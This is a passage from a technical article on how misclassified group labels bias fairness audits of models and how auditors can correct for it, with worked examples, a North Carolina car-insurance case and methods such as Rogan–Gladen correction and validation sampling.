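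If the label's sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, the multiplier lies between 0 and 1. The measured disparity is then smaller than the true one but has the same sign, and a model that treats both groups equally still appears to do so. If they add up to exactly 1, the label carries no information about the group and the measured disparity is zero. If they add up to less than 1, swapping the names of the groups would improve the label, and the measured disparity has the opposite sign from the true one.

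The formula applies to differences. Ratios also shrink, but by an amount that depends on the rates. In the example, the model misses patients in B at three times the rate for A, but the measured ratio is 2.4.

### Why small groups are affected most

Now suppose that only 100 of the 10,000 sick patients belong to B and nothing else changes. The records correctly place 70 of them in B, but also place 2% of A's 9,900 patients there, which is 198 people. Nearly three-quarters of the patients recorded as B actually belong to A, and the 20-point disparity is measured as 5.2 points. The next table separates the effect of leaving out members of B from the effect of wrongly including members of A.

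| Sick patients in B | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | NPV | Measured disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 79.5% | 96.7% | 15.3 points |
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 100% | 96.8% | 19.4 points |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 84.7% | 100% | 16.9 points |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 26.1% | 99.7% | 5.2 points |
| 100 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 100% | 99.7% | 19.9 points |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 33.6% | 100% | 6.7 points |

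When group B is much smaller than group A, mislabeling 30% of B's members as A (a sensitivity of 70%) barely changes the measured disparity, because the members still labeled B are typical of B and the mislabeled ones are a small share of those labeled A. Mislabeling 2% of A's members as B (a specificity of 98%) distorts the disparity far more, because they can make up a large share of those labeled B.

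The multiplier can also be written in terms of sensitivity *s*, specificity *t*, the true share *p* of sick patients who are in B, and the share *q* whom the records place there:

PPV + NPV − 1 = *p*(1 − *p*)(*s* + *t* − 1) / *q*(1 − *q*)

With 100 members, *p* is 1% and *q* is 2.7%. People wrongly labeled as members make the recorded group nearly three times its true size, and the multiplier falls to 0.26.

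Simulations show the same dependence on group size. Jurek, Greenland and colleagues (2005), in *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects*, simulated studies of an exposure that doubled the risk of a disease, a true risk ratio of 2. When a tenth of the people were exposed, lowering sensitivity to 0.8 reduced the average measured ratio only to 1.95, while lowering specificity to 0.8 reduced it to 1.36. When half were exposed, sensitivity mattered slightly more: lowering it reduced the average to 1.71, compared with 1.83 for specificity. Hempenius, Groenwold and colleagues (2021), in *Drug exposure misclassification in pharmacoepidemiology*, compared drug records that missed a quarter of real users with records in which a quarter of the listed users did not take the drug. The missed users distorted the results more only when over 40% to 50% of people took the drug,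 a share well above that of most minority groups in an audit.

According to the formula, a disparity measured in the New South Wales hospital data would shrink by about 5% with the original entries and by about 14% with the "ever recorded" rule for combining linked records. That rule finds the most members of the group, but it also includes more people who don't belong to it, so it is the worse choice for measuring a disparity, as long as the error is nondifferential.

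### Matching the error rates to the measure

A false negative rate covers only sick patients, so the multiplier must be calculated from the label's predictive values among sick patients. Predictive values for all patients can mislead even when the label's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both populations, because predictive values also depend on the group's share of the population.

Suppose the 10,000 sick patients come from a hospital with 100,000 patients. The disease is less common in B, which makes up 20% of all patients but 10% of the sick. With the same sensitivity of 0.70 and specificity of 0.98, the label's positive predictive value among all patients is 89.7% and its negative predictive value is 92.9%. The multiplier is then 0.826 instead of 0.763. An auditor who used it to undo the shrinkage would estimate the disparity at 18.5 points instead of 20.

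Lamy and colleagues deal with this by defining a separate pair of error rates among people with the outcome. They show that an equal opportunity audit requires only that pair, which they note is often easier to estimate directly. By the same logic, auditing a false positive rate requires the label's predictive values among patients without the disease, and auditing the model's own positive predictive value requires them among the patients it flagged. One validation sample can supply all of these if it contains enough people of each kind.

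### When label errors depend on the model's mistakes

The formula does not hold under differential error, because the members of B who appear in the recorded group are no longer typical of B. The next table uses the earlier example with 1,000 patients in B. Specificity stays at 0.98, but sensitivity differs between the patients the model missed and those it found.

| Sensitivity, missed patients in B | Sensitivity, found patients in B | Measured rate, B | Measured rate, A | Measured disparity |
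|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 25.9% | 10.7% | 15.3 points |
| 0.83 | 0.65 | 30.2% | 10.2% | 20.0 points |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 33.1% | 10.0% | 23.1 points |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 9.0% | 12.3% | −3.3 points |

The true disparity is 20 points in every row. In the second row, the label errors happen to cancel out. In the third, the records correctly label most of the patients the model failed but mislabel many of those it served well, so the measured disparity is too large. This could happen if missed patients came back sicker and staff corrected their records on later visits. In the last row, the records mislabel most of the patients the model failed, and the model appears to do worse for A.

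The last two labels each have an overall sensitivity of 69% and place 870 patients in B. One overstates the disparity and the other reverses it, but an auditor who compared the labels with patients' own answers without splitting the sample by the model's result would find them equally accurate.

Label error can be differential even without a direct link between the label and the model, because both may depend on a third factor, such as remoteness, which affected the accuracy of hospital labels in Western Australia. Suppose half of B's 1,000 sick patients live in remote areas, where sensitivity is 0.9 and the model misses 40%, and half live in cities, where sensitivity is 0.5 and the model misses 20%. The label error is nondifferential within each half, and overall sensitivity is still 0.70. But the recorded group contains too many remote patients, so the disparity appears as 17.7 points instead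 of 15.3. If the model instead missed 40% of the city patients and 20% of the remote ones, the disparity would appear as 12.8 points.

Hempenius and colleagues simulated this mechanism for a drug that had no effect. Half of the patients had a risk factor that doubled their risk of the outcome, and the drug records had an error rate of 20% in one half and 40% in the other. The drug appeared to lower the risk by 5%. They concluded that error rates had to differ quite a lot between subgroups before the bias mattered clinically.

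That conclusion is less reassuring for groups smaller than the one in the simulation, where a tenth of the patients took the drug. Suppose instead that group B has 100 of the 10,000 sick patients, and the model misses 10% of the patients in both groups. The group label has a sensitivity of 0.70 throughout, but its specificity is 0.96 for the patients the model missed and 0.98 for those it found. This difference creates an apparent disparity of 6.4 points where none exists, which is larger than the 5.2 points that a real 20-point disparity produced under nondifferential error. A validation sample would need to be large to detect a difference of two percentage points in specificity.

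Grouping a continuous trait can also make the error differential. Suppose an auditor compares patients over and under 65, some recorded ages are off by a few years, and the model's miss rate rises with age. Nearly all the patients placed in the wrong age group are close to 65. Their ages fall between those of most patients in the two groups, so the model's miss rate for them is not typical of either group. Jurek and colleagues warn that categorizing a continuous measurement, or merging categories, can have this effect even when the original error was nondifferential.

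The shrinkage rule also assumes that errors in the group label are independent of errors in the outcome. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* (2026) lists dependent errors among the rule's exceptions and gives the example of a questionnaire that asks about both the exposure and the disease. In a hospital, dependent errors could come from an overstretched clinic that enters a default race and leaves out diagnoses. Patients from B whose diagnosis is missing are left out of the false negative rate, and those with a recorded diagnosis are more likely to come from clinics that record race carefully.

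### Chance in a single audit

Even when every condition for shrinkage holds, the measured disparity shrinks only on average over many repetitions of a study. An auditor has one dataset, and the disparity measured in it may not be smaller than the true one. Whitcomb and Naimi (2020), in *Things Don’t Always Go as Expected*, distinguish bias, the average error across repetitions, from the error in a particular result.

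In one worked example, 100 of 1,000 exposed people and 50 of 1,000 unexposed people have a disease, so the risk ratio is 2.00. If the records correctly list exactly 90% of the exposed people as exposed, among cases and non-cases alike, the measured ratio is 1.83. But when each exposed person has a 90% chance of being recorded correctly, the share recorded correctly is seldom exactly 90% among both cases and non-cases. If it is 92% among cases and 87% among non-cases, the measured ratio is 2.04, slightly above the true ratio.

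Whitcomb and Naimi then simulated 500 studies of 5,000 people each, with 10% exposed and a true ratio of 2. At a sensitivity of 0.95 and perfect specificity, the wrong labels gave a higher ratio than the right ones in 46% of the studies. Most of these overestimates were small because the average bias was tiny. When specificity was also 0.95, the bias was much larger and the share of studies with overestimates fell to 3%.

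Jurek and colleagues compared each simulated result with the true ratio, so their figures include sampling variation as well as label error. They simulated studies of 10,000 people, half of them exposed, with a true ratio of 1.5 and sensitivity and specificity of 0.8. The measured ratio averaged 1.28. When 1% of unexposed people had the outcome, 19% of the simulated studies gave a ratio above 1.5, and 9% gave a ratio below 1, which is in the wrong direction. When 10% of unexposed people had the outcome, nearly all the results fell between 1 and 1.5.

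Audits of small groups resemble the first case. If the 10,000-patient example were a tenth of its size, with 1,000 sick patients and 100 in B, the recorded group would contain about 88 people. The measured disparity would average 15.3 points, with a standard error of about 4.8 points. By the normal approximation, about one audit in six would measure a disparity above the true 20 points, so an auditor cannot be sure that the true disparity is larger than any one result.

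More data reduces sampling variation but makes label error harder to notice. A standard confidence interval accounts only for sampling variation, not label error, so it narrows around the wrong number as the sample grows. With 1,000 sick patients, a typical 95% interval would run from about 6 to 25 points and include the true value, while with 10,000 it would run from about 12 to 18 points and exclude it. Kurbucz (2026), in *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities*, gives an extreme case in which analysts turn probabilities of group membership into single labels by picking the most likely group. In his main simulation, the resulting 95% interval was 39% narrower than the correct one and contained the true value 1% of the time.

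### Three or more groups

Most audits compare more than two groups, and nondifferential error can then widen a disparity. Suppose a model misses 10% of 8,000 sick patients in group A, 30% of 1,000 in group B and 12% of 1,000 in group C. The only label error is that the records list 20% of B's patients as C. The model then missed 180 of the 1,200 patients recorded as C (120 from C and 60 from B), or 15%. The measured disparity between C and A is 5 points, but the true disparity is 2. If the model had missed only 8% of C's patients, the measured rate would be 11.7%, and C would appear worse off than A even though it was better off.

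In this example, some members of B are recorded as C and some members of C as B, but the errors never involve A. These errors shrink the difference between B and C from 18 points to 15, as in the two-group case. Fosgate (2006), in *Non-differential measurement error does not always bias diagnostic likelihood ratios*, explains the general pattern for odds ratios. When two categories are mistaken only for each other, the comparison between them moves toward no difference unless the errors are extreme, while comparisons with a third category can move either way. *Information bias*, a chapter from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, describes a related effect for ordered categories, in which an intermediate exposure can look riskier than it is and the highest exposure less risky.

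Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, derive the general formula. Let *n*(*k*) be the number of people truly in group *k*, *P*(*k*→*j*) the probability that the records place a member of *k* in group *j*, and *m*(*k*) the true average outcome in group *k*. These probabilities are the entries of the misclassification matrix. The recorded group *j* then contains about *n*(*k*) × *P*(*k*→*j*) people from each group *k*. If the error is nondifferential, those people have *k*'s average outcome, and the measured average for *j* is approximately:

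Σ *n*(*k*) · *P*(*k*→*j*) · *m*(*k*) / Σ *n*(*k*) · *P*(*k*→*j*)

Both sums run over all the true groups. The measured average for a recorded group is a weighted average of the true groups' averages, where each weight is the share of the recorded group that comes from that true group. With two groups, the expression reduces to the weighted averages used earlier. An auditor who knows the matrix can also reverse the calculation to recover the true averages.

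Xin and colleagues state the result for regression coefficients. An audit by regression predicts an outcome, such as a price, from people's groups. If the group labels are the only inputs, each group's coefficient is its average outcome, or the difference between that average and a reference group's. When labels are wrong, a recorded group's coefficient therefore mixes the true effects of several groups, including groups that the coefficient's name doesn't mention.

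Two groups that a model treats alike can appear to differ if one has better labels. Hempenius and colleagues simulated two drugs that each doubled the risk of an outcome. The first drug's recorded users included 20% who did not take it, and the second's included 40%. Including these non-users lowered the measured risk ratios to 1.8 and 1.6, so the second drug appeared 11% safer than the first. Similarly, a model that failed Black and Hispanic patients equally could seem to perform worse for the group with better labels.

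Mixing can create an apparent disparity between two groups with the same true average, but only if another group's average differs. In Florida, the hospital labels raised the risk ratio for severe complications between Native and White mothers from 1.00 to 1.77, but mixing explains only part of that increase. About three-quarters of the mothers whom hospitals recorded as Native belonged to other groups. Even if all of them had had the same risk as Black mothers, 1.82 times that of White mothers, mixing would have produced a ratio of only about 1.6. The rest of the increase must come from chance or from label errors related to the complications.

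### Car insurance in North Carolina

In September 2023, Colorado's insurance regulator drafted a test for racial disparities in life insurance. Insurers would infer customers' race from their names and addresses, then use regression to compare decisions and prices between the inferred groups. Xin and colleagues wanted to check the results of such a regression against data with the true groups. North Carolina's public voter register includes voters' names, addresses and self-reported race.

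The researchers selected 1,851,858 voters with driving licences in the 100 ZIP codes (postcode areas) with the most voters. From a price-comparison website, they collected the average monthly car insurance premium for each combination of ZIP code, age and gender, based on a standard driver with a clean record, good credit, minimum cover and a 2017 Honda Accord. They assigned each voter the premium for their combination. To infer each voter's race, they then applied an extension of BISG to first name, surname and ZIP code, and assigned the most likely group.

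| Inferred group | Voters with the label | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 26,848 | 66.7% | 56.9% |
| Black | 379,681 | 73.9% | 64.7% |
| Hispanic | 100,668 | 74.0% | 79.5% |
| Other | 36,709 | 20.0% | 13.4% |
| White | 1,307,952 | 86.1% | 91.0% |

Xin and colleagues report predictive values as "accuracy" and write that the inference classified Black voters with relatively high accuracy, 73.9%. That figure is the share of voters labelled Black who reported being Black. Of the 433,825 voters who reported being Black, the inference labelled 280,480 (about 65%) as Black and 140,072 as White. That 65% is the sensitivity, which can be calculated from the same counts but does not appear in the paper's table.

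The researchers ran three regressions, all with White voters as the reference group. The first used actual premiums and self-reported race. The second replaced each voter's premium with the average for the voter's self-reported group and compared those averages across the inferred groups. This removes variation within each self-reported group, so it isolates the effect of mixing. The third used actual premiums and inferred race, as an insurer without self-reported data would.

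| Premium gap to White voters, per month | Self-reported race | Mixing alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Other | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

The voter counts are enough to reproduce the mixing figure for Black voters. Of the voters labelled Black, 73.9% were Black, 21.6% were White, and the rest were from other groups. Weighting each true group's gap from the true White average by its share puts the average premium for voters labelled Black $2.08 above that average. Of the voters labelled White, 10.7% were Black and some were from other groups, which puts their average $0.37 above the true White average. The difference between the two labelled groups is therefore $1.71.

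Mixing reduced the gap by 18% for Asian voters and by 36% for Black voters, although the Asian label had the lower predictive value. The Asian gap shrank less because many voters wrongly labelled Asian came from the "Other" group, whose premiums were even higher than those of Asian voters. The average for the recorded Asian group therefore hardly changed, and nearly all the reduction in its gap came from a change in the average for the recorded White group. Kurbucz proves more generally that replacing probabilities with single labels can preserve some comparisons between groups and badly distort others. A label's accuracy for one group is therefore a poor guide to the error in that group's measured disparity.

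Xin and colleagues also prove that mixing must reduce the overall spread of the group averages if the errors leave each group's expected size unchanged and as many people move from one group to another as move back. They describe the exchange between Black and White voters as comparatively balanced, but the number of Black voters labelled White was 1.7 times the number of White voters labelled Black, so the theorem does not strictly cover their data. The shrinkage in the table does not depend on the theorem, because it is calculated directly from the counts.

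If the labelling errors had been unrelated to premiums within each racial group, they would have hidden about a third of the Black–White gap. The regression on inferred race instead overstated the gap by 29%, because the errors were differential. Premiums in the dataset depend only on ZIP code, age and gender, and the race inference also used ZIP code. It was more likely to label a resident Black in areas where many residents are Black, and premiums in those areas tended to be higher. As a result, White voters labelled Black tended to live in areas with high premiums, and Black voters labelled White tended to live in areas with low premiums.

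In this invented example, label errors make a gap look larger than it is. Two areas each have 1,000 residents, all Black or White. In the first, 800 residents are Black and everyone pays $36. In the second, 200 are Black and everyone pays $30. Black residents pay $34.80 on average and White residents pay $31.20, a gap of $3.60. Suppose an analyst labels all residents with the majority group of their area. The label's sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values are 80%, so if the errors were unrelated to price within each racial group, the measured gap would shrink to $2.16. Instead it grows to $6, because both the label and the price depend only on where people live. Real inference also uses names, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

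Xin and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing each group's inferred and true voter counts in each ZIP code. For every 100 Black voters a ZIP code had beyond the average share, the inference assigned about 22 more people to the Black group than it otherwise would have. The figure for White voters was about 18. (The paper defines the error as the true count minus the inferred one, but its reported intercepts and its interpretation both fit the opposite subtraction.) Adjusting for income, poverty and unemployment lowered the figures to about 18 and 13. Errors beyond what racial composition predicted were still associated with premiums, though the evidence was weaker for Black voters than for White voters.

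Control variables did not remove the overstatement. Adjusted for age and gender, the Black–White gap was $2.55 by self-reported race and $3.26 by inferred race. When the researchers also adjusted for the ZIP codes' income, poverty and unemployment, the gaps were $1.74 and $2.27. For Asian and Hispanic voters, the adjusted gaps differed by only a few cents between the two sets of labels. Since mixing should have reduced the gaps measured with inferred race, two errors probably cancelled out, and an auditor could not count on that elsewhere.

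The amplification is probably stronger here than in most audits. Everyone of the same age and gender in a ZIP code has the same premium in this dataset, so race can affect the price only through where people live and how old they are. Loan decisions and medical errors also vary between neighbours, for reasons that can't be predicted from an address. In lending, Xin and colleagues cite mortgage studies by Baines and Courchane and by Zhang in which inferred race overstated disparities, but also work on loan approvals by Greenwald and colleagues in which it understated them.

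An auditor who has only totals for each area can overstate a disparity even when the label error is nondifferential. *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* explains that this happens because label errors change each area's recorded composition but not its average outcome. Suppose a model misses 30% of sick patients in group B and 10% in group A everywhere, and B makes up 10% of sick patients in one area and 50% in another. The model then misses 12% of sick patients in the first area and 20% in the second. Dividing this 8-point rise by the 40-point rise in B's share gives the correct disparity of 20 points. If the label identifies B with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.98, B's recorded shares are 8.8% and 36%. That is a rise of only 27.2 points, so the same calculation gives a disparity of 29.4 points. With individual records, the same label would have made the disparity look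 too small.

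## Correcting a disparity when the error rates are known

An auditor who knows a label's sensitivity and specificity can calculate the true counts from the recorded ones. The arithmetic is short, but small mistakes in the assumed rates can change the answer substantially.

### The correction for one count

The correction starts from the earlier formula for recorded counts, with sensitivity *s* and specificity *t*. For the sick patients whom a model missed:

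recorded count = *s* × true count + (1 − *t*) × (total − true count)

The total covers all the missed patients, whatever their group. Rearranging gives:

true count = (recorded count − (1 − *t*) × total) / (*s* + *t* − 1)

If nobody belonged to B, the records would still list (1 − *t*) × total patients in B by mistake. Each true member raises the expected count by *s* + *t* − 1, because a member has a chance *s* of being listed in B and an outsider has a chance 1 − *t*. The formula therefore subtracts (1 − *t*) × total from the recorded count and divides the result by *s* + *t* − 1.

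In the earlier example of 10,000 sick patients, sensitivity was 0.70 and specificity 0.98. The model missed 1,200 patients, 228 of them recorded in B, and found 8,800, of whom 652 were recorded in B. The corrected counts are:

missed: (228 − 0.02 × 1,200) / 0.68 = 300

found: (652 − 0.02 × 8,800) / 0.68 = 700

The false negative rate for B is therefore 30%. Subtracting B's patients from the totals leaves 9,000 patients in A, 900 of whom were missed, so A's false negative rate is 10%. The corrected disparity is 20 points, which matches the true value, compared with the measured 15.3.

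The formula is named after Rogan and Gladen (1978), who gave it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* as a way to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it makes mistakes. A year earlier, Barron had published a matrix version for two-by-two tables of exposure and disease. Barron's version allows for errors in both variables but assumes that the errors are nondifferential and independent of each other (Tang, Lyles and colleagues, 2013, *Extended Matrix and Inverse Matrix Methods Utilizing Internal Validation Data*). Greenland and Kleinbaum extended it to differential error and larger tables in *Correcting for misclassification in two-way tables and matched-pair studies*.

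*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula when one language model grades another's answers. The grader also has a sensitivity and a specificity, which the formula uses to correct the share of answers the grader marks as right.

### When the assumed rates are wrong

The next table applies the correction to the same records with different assumed specificities. Sensitivity stays at 0.70, and the true specificity is 0.98.

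| Assumed specificity | Missed in B | Found in B | False negative rate, B | Corrected disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 313 | 817 | 27.7% | 17.7 points |
| 0.98 | 300 | 700 | 30.0% | 20.0 points |
| 0.97 | 287 | 579 | 33.1% | 23.1 points |
| 0.95 | 258 | 326 | 44.2% | 34.2 points |
| 0.93 | 229 | 57 | 80.0% | 70.0 points |
| 0.92 | 213 | −84 | impossible | impossible |

An error of one percentage point in specificity changes the estimated disparity by two or three points, and larger errors soon produce absurd values. Sensitivity matters far less here because both of B's counts are divided by the same *s* + *t* − 1, which cancels out of the false negative rate. An auditor who assumed a sensitivity of 0.60 would estimate B's size as 1,172 instead of 1,000 but still get a disparity of 20.4 points.

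The negative count in the last row shows that the assumed rates could not have produced these records. With a specificity of 0.92, about 704 of the 8,800 found patients would appear in B even if none belonged there, but the records list only 652. Ignoring chance variation, the specificity among found patients must be at least 92.6%. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, recommend dropping such combinations from any analysis that tries a range of rates. Replacing the negative count with zero would be misleading, because the auditor would then report that the model misses every patient in B. A positive count does not confirm the assumed rates either, since a specificity of 0.93 gives two positive counts and a disparity of 70 points.

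Using one pair of error rates for both outcomes also assumes that the rates are the same for each outcome. In the earlier case, sensitivity was 83% for the missed patients in B and 65% for the found ones, and the errors happened to cancel out. Correcting the records with the overall sensitivity of 70.4% would raise the disparity from the true 20 points to 26.1. Correcting each count with its own sensitivity recovers the true counts of 300 missed and 700 found.

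Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem when comparing two language models. On biology questions, the graders' sensitivity and specificity added up to at most 1.18 for one model's answers and at least 1.38 for the other's. When Fiedler used error rates from one model's answers to correct both models' scores, one comparison showed the worse model ahead with high confidence.

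### Why corrected results vary more

The correction divides the measured disparity by a number below 1, which magnifies chance variation along with the disparity. In the 10,000-patient example, the standard error rises from 1.5 points for the measured disparity of 15.3 points to 2.0 points for the corrected disparity of 20 points, even if the auditor knows the error rates exactly. Because the disparity and its standard error grow by about the same factor, the correction gives a better estimate of the disparity's size but no stronger evidence that a disparity exists.

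Correction increases the standard error more when the label is less informative. In the formula from Edwards and colleagues, the standard error of a corrected share is the uncorrected standard error divided by *s* + *t* − 1. The standard error grows by about half when *s* + *t* − 1 is 0.68, and fivefold when it is 0.2. Fiedler cites work by Greiner showing that a corrected estimate can be further from the truth, on average, than the uncorrected one.

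In practice the error rates are estimates, which adds more variation to the corrected figure. Edwards and colleagues give the example of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of whom (5.3%) had a positive rapid test for HIV. In a separate validation study, the test had been positive for 208 of 221 infected women and negative for 31 of 32 uninfected women. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, but the standard error rises from 1.5 points to 3.7. About four-fifths of the variance comes from the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 women, one of whom had a false positive. The corrected prevalence would have been 5.7% with no false positives and −1.0% with two.

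The same problem arose in an AI evaluation, *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which used a language model to judge whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the specificity of those judgements was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

### Three or more groups

With several groups, the auditor writes one equation for each recorded group and solves them together. In the earlier example, the records list 20% of group B's patients as C and make no other errors. They list 240 of the missed patients in B and 180 in C. Since only 80% of B's members are recorded in B, the true number of missed patients in B is 240 / 0.8 = 300. The records placed 20% of those 300 in C, so C's true number is 180 − 60 = 120. The same steps correct the total number of sick patients from 800 in B and 1,200 in C to 1,000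 in each. C's false negative rate therefore falls from the measured 15% to the true 12%.

When errors run in every direction, the equations no longer separate so neatly, and the auditor inverts the misclassification matrix:

recorded counts = *M* × true counts, so true counts = *M*⁻¹ × recorded counts

Each column of *M* gives the probabilities that a member of one true group is recorded under each label. With five groups, the auditor has to know 20 probabilities, or 40 if the errors differ between missed and found patients. No correction is possible if two groups have identical columns, because the data then can't be used to tell those groups apart. If the columns are similar, the inverse of *M* contains large numbers, so small errors in *M* become large errors in the corrected counts.

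### Correcting with predictive values

Marshall proposed a more direct method in 1990. The auditor uses the share of people with each label who belong to B, rather than how the records label the members of each group. The auditor then multiplies and adds, without inverting anything. The next table gives the shares for the 10,000-patient example.

| Recorded group and outcome | Patients | Truly in B | Share in B |
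|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded in B, missed | 228 | 210 | 92.1% |
| Recorded in B, found | 652 | 490 | 75.2% |
| Recorded in A, missed | 972 | 90 | 9.3% |
| Recorded in A, found | 8,148 | 210 | 2.6% |

The corrected number of missed patients in B is 92.1% of 228 plus 9.3% of 972, or 300. These sums can never be negative.

Nouri, Zare and Ayatollahi (2013) point out in *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio* that nondifferential error does not make these shares equal for missed and found patients. They differ here because B makes up 25% of the missed patients and 8% of the found ones. An auditor who used the overall shares for both (79.5% of patients recorded in B and 3.3% of those recorded in A are truly in B) would get a disparity of 10.4 points, which is further from the true 20 than the uncorrected 15.3.

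*Matrix Methods for Estimating Odds Ratios with Misclassified Exposure Data* (Morrissey and Spiegelman, 1999) reports that correcting with predictive values is always more precise than inverting the matrix when the error is differential. But predictive values from another hospital are unlikely to fit if its groups differ in size from those in the audited data, so the auditor usually needs a validation sample from that data.

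### Drawing the validation sample

Tenenbein proposed the basic design in 1970, and Evans, Guttman and colleagues describe it in *Bayesian Analysis of Binary Data Subject to Misclassification*. The analyst classifies everyone with a cheap, fallible method and also classifies some of them with an accurate, expensive one. For a group label, the accurate method is usually to ask the person. Tang and colleagues recommend drawing this subsample at random from the study itself, because the analyst can then estimate differential error directly instead of assuming there is none.

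The auditor can draw a random sample within each of the four combinations of recorded group and outcome, so that all four are represented. Suppose the auditor can afford to question 400 of the 10,000 patients. The next table gives the approximate standard error that the validation sample would contribute to the estimated disparity under different sampling plans.

| Use of the 400 answers | Standard error |
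|---|---|
| Random sample, ignoring the records of everyone else | 7.4 points |
| Random sample, correction by predictive values | 4.9 points |
| 100 patients from each combination, correction by predictive values | 4.7 points |
| Best division between combinations, correction by predictive values | 3.8 points |
| Random sample, correction by one sensitivity and one specificity | 2.0 points |

The best division assigns about 330 of the 400 interviews to patients recorded in A, including 210 to those the model found. Most of the interviews go to this group because the members of B who are missing from B's list are recorded in A. If the auditor interviews only 100 of the 8,148 patients who were recorded in A and found by the model, two or three will probably belong to B. Each will represent about 81 patients, so finding one more or one fewer changes the result noticeably.

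The last plan has the smallest standard error because it assumes nondifferential error and pools the answers across outcomes. If that assumption is wrong, the estimate will be precise but biased. Auditors can test the assumption with the validation sample, but a sample of 400 would contain only about 40 members of B, too few to reveal a moderate difference in sensitivity.

How the auditor draws the sample also affects which rates the auditor can read directly from it. Suppose the auditor questions equal numbers of patients recorded in A and in B. The predictive values will be right, but the sample will underrepresent patients recorded in B, including members of A whose label is wrong. The label's apparent sensitivity will therefore be 96% instead of 70%, and its apparent specificity 83% instead of 98%. Greenland and Kleinbaum warn that a study's design can change error rates in this way.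 Weighting each answer by the number of patients it represents corrects both figures.

Nonresponse can also bias a random sample. One field study found that 28% of patients were uncomfortable telling a clerk their race, and that Black patients were less comfortable than White patients. If people in B who had a bad experience are the least willing to answer, the sample will understate how many of the missed patients belong to B.

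### Carrying the sample's error into the result

An analyst can account for sampling error in the validation data by repeating the correction many times. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a language model to judge whether pairs of review comments made similar points, did this 10,000 times. Each round resampled the papers under review, drew a new sensitivity and specificity from the range consistent with the validation data, and applied the Rogan–Gladen formula. The spread of the results gave the confidence interval.

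Treating estimated error rates as exact can make a corrected result look far too certain. Burstyn and Luta (2025), in *Advice on better utilization of validation data to adjust odds ratios*, re-examined a study of night work and breast cancer. Its validation data compared women's own reports with payroll records, and included only 58 women with cancer who had actually worked nights. The study treated the error rates as exact and reported a corrected odds ratio of 1.05, with an interval of 0.95 to 1.16. Burstyn and Luta allowed for uncertainty in the rates and got 0.98, with an interval of 0.30 to 1.71. The published interval seems to rule out a large effect in either direction, but the wider one is compatible with night workers having anywhere from less than a third to 1.7 times the odds of cancer of other women.

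Multiple imputation builds the same uncertainty into the data. The analyst fits a model to the validation sample that predicts a person's true group from the recorded group and the outcome. For everyone else, the analyst draws a group at random from the predicted probabilities, calculates the disparity, then repeats this with new draws. The estimate is the average disparity across rounds, and its uncertainty combines the variation between rounds with the ordinary sampling error. Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues (2022), in *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, set out a closely related procedure for wrong diagnosis codes that also redraws the prediction model's coefficients in every round, because they too come from a limited sample.

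The imputation model must include whether the audited model missed the patient so that imputation can handle differential error. Otherwise, the draws would use the overall shares, and the disparity would again come out near 10.4 points. Keogh and White (2014), in *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*, contrast imputation with regression calibration, a common method that replaces each doubtful value with its expected value and relies on nondifferential error. Imputation can also easily include other influences on label accuracy, such as the hospital or the patient's age, but each one leaves fewer validation answers for each combination of factors.

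### When nobody has the right answer

Sometimes the auditor has several imperfect records of each person's group but no reference to check them against. Latent-class analysis treats the true group as a hidden variable and finds the group size and error rates that best explain how often the records agree. Walter and Irwig, in *Estimation of test error rates, disease prevalence and relative risk*, review the conditions under which this works.

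The analyst usually needs at least three records to have as many independent figures as unknowns. Three yes-or-no records can form eight patterns, whose shares must add up to 1, so the data supply seven independent figures. There are also seven unknowns, which are the group's share of the population and a sensitivity and specificity for each record. Two records supply only three figures for five unknowns, so the analyst must add assumptions, for example that each record has the same error rates in two populations where the group's share differs.

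The method usually assumes that, within each true group, an error in one record does not make an error in another more likely. This is often false for group labels, because hospitals copy old entries and some people never disclose their group to any institution. Suppose 300 of B's 1,000 members never disclose it, each record correctly lists any of the other 700 with a probability of 90%, and no record lists anyone else as a member of B. A latent-class model will estimate that B has 700 members and that each record has a sensitivity of 90%, when the true sensitivity is 63%. These estimates fit the data perfectly, so no test of fit would reveal the error.

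### The same correction in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers also arrived at the Rogan–Gladen formula through work on quantification, the task of estimating how many items in a collection belong to a class without needing to know which ones. Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, apply quantification to audits where the company has no group labels for its customers but has a smaller auxiliary dataset with group labels.

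The auditor runs the audited model on the auxiliary data and separates the people it accepts from those it rejects. For each of these two sets, the auditor trains a classifier to predict group membership from the other information on file. The auditor then applies each classifier to the customers who received the same decision, counts those predicted to be in B, and corrects the count for the classifier's sensitivity and specificity. This gives B's share of accepted customers and of rejected customers. The auditor can then calculate each group's acceptance rate from these shares and the numbers of accepted and rejected customers.

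Fabris and colleagues tested several versions on three public datasets: Adult (income, with sex as the group), COMPAS (reoffending, with race) and CreditCard (default, with sex). In one experiment, they varied the groups' shares among accepted or rejected people in the audited data. In another, they varied only the amount of auxiliary data, which had the same composition as the audited data. The table gives the average absolute error, in percentage points, in the estimated difference in acceptance rates.

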